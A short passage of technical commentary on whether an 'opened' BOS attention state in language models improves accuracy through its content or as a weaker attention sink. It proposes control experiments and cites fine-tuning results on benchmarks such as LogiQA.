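The opened BOS state might improve accuracy because of its content, or because it is a weaker attention sink and leaves more attention for the prompt. The gains therefore don't show that ordinary models can already use context from BOS, which never held any during their training.

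Researchers could separate these two explanations by averaging the opened BOS state over many prompts and loading that average for every new prompt. The BOS state would again be constant and contain no information about the current prompt, but it should attract about as little attention as the opened states did. If accuracy stayed at the higher level, the content of BOS would not be the reason for the gain. Researchers could also test the content directly by swapping the opened states of two prompts. If later tokens use that content, the answers to each prompt should move towards those for the other.

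A model trained with an open first row could learn to use what BOS contains. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on two benchmarks, with and without the open row, and the models scored higher with it in all six comparisons. The largest difference was 3.07 points on LogiQA, or 20 of 651 questions, and each comparison used a single run. In a model with an open first row, position 0 would no longer work as a negative control for probes.
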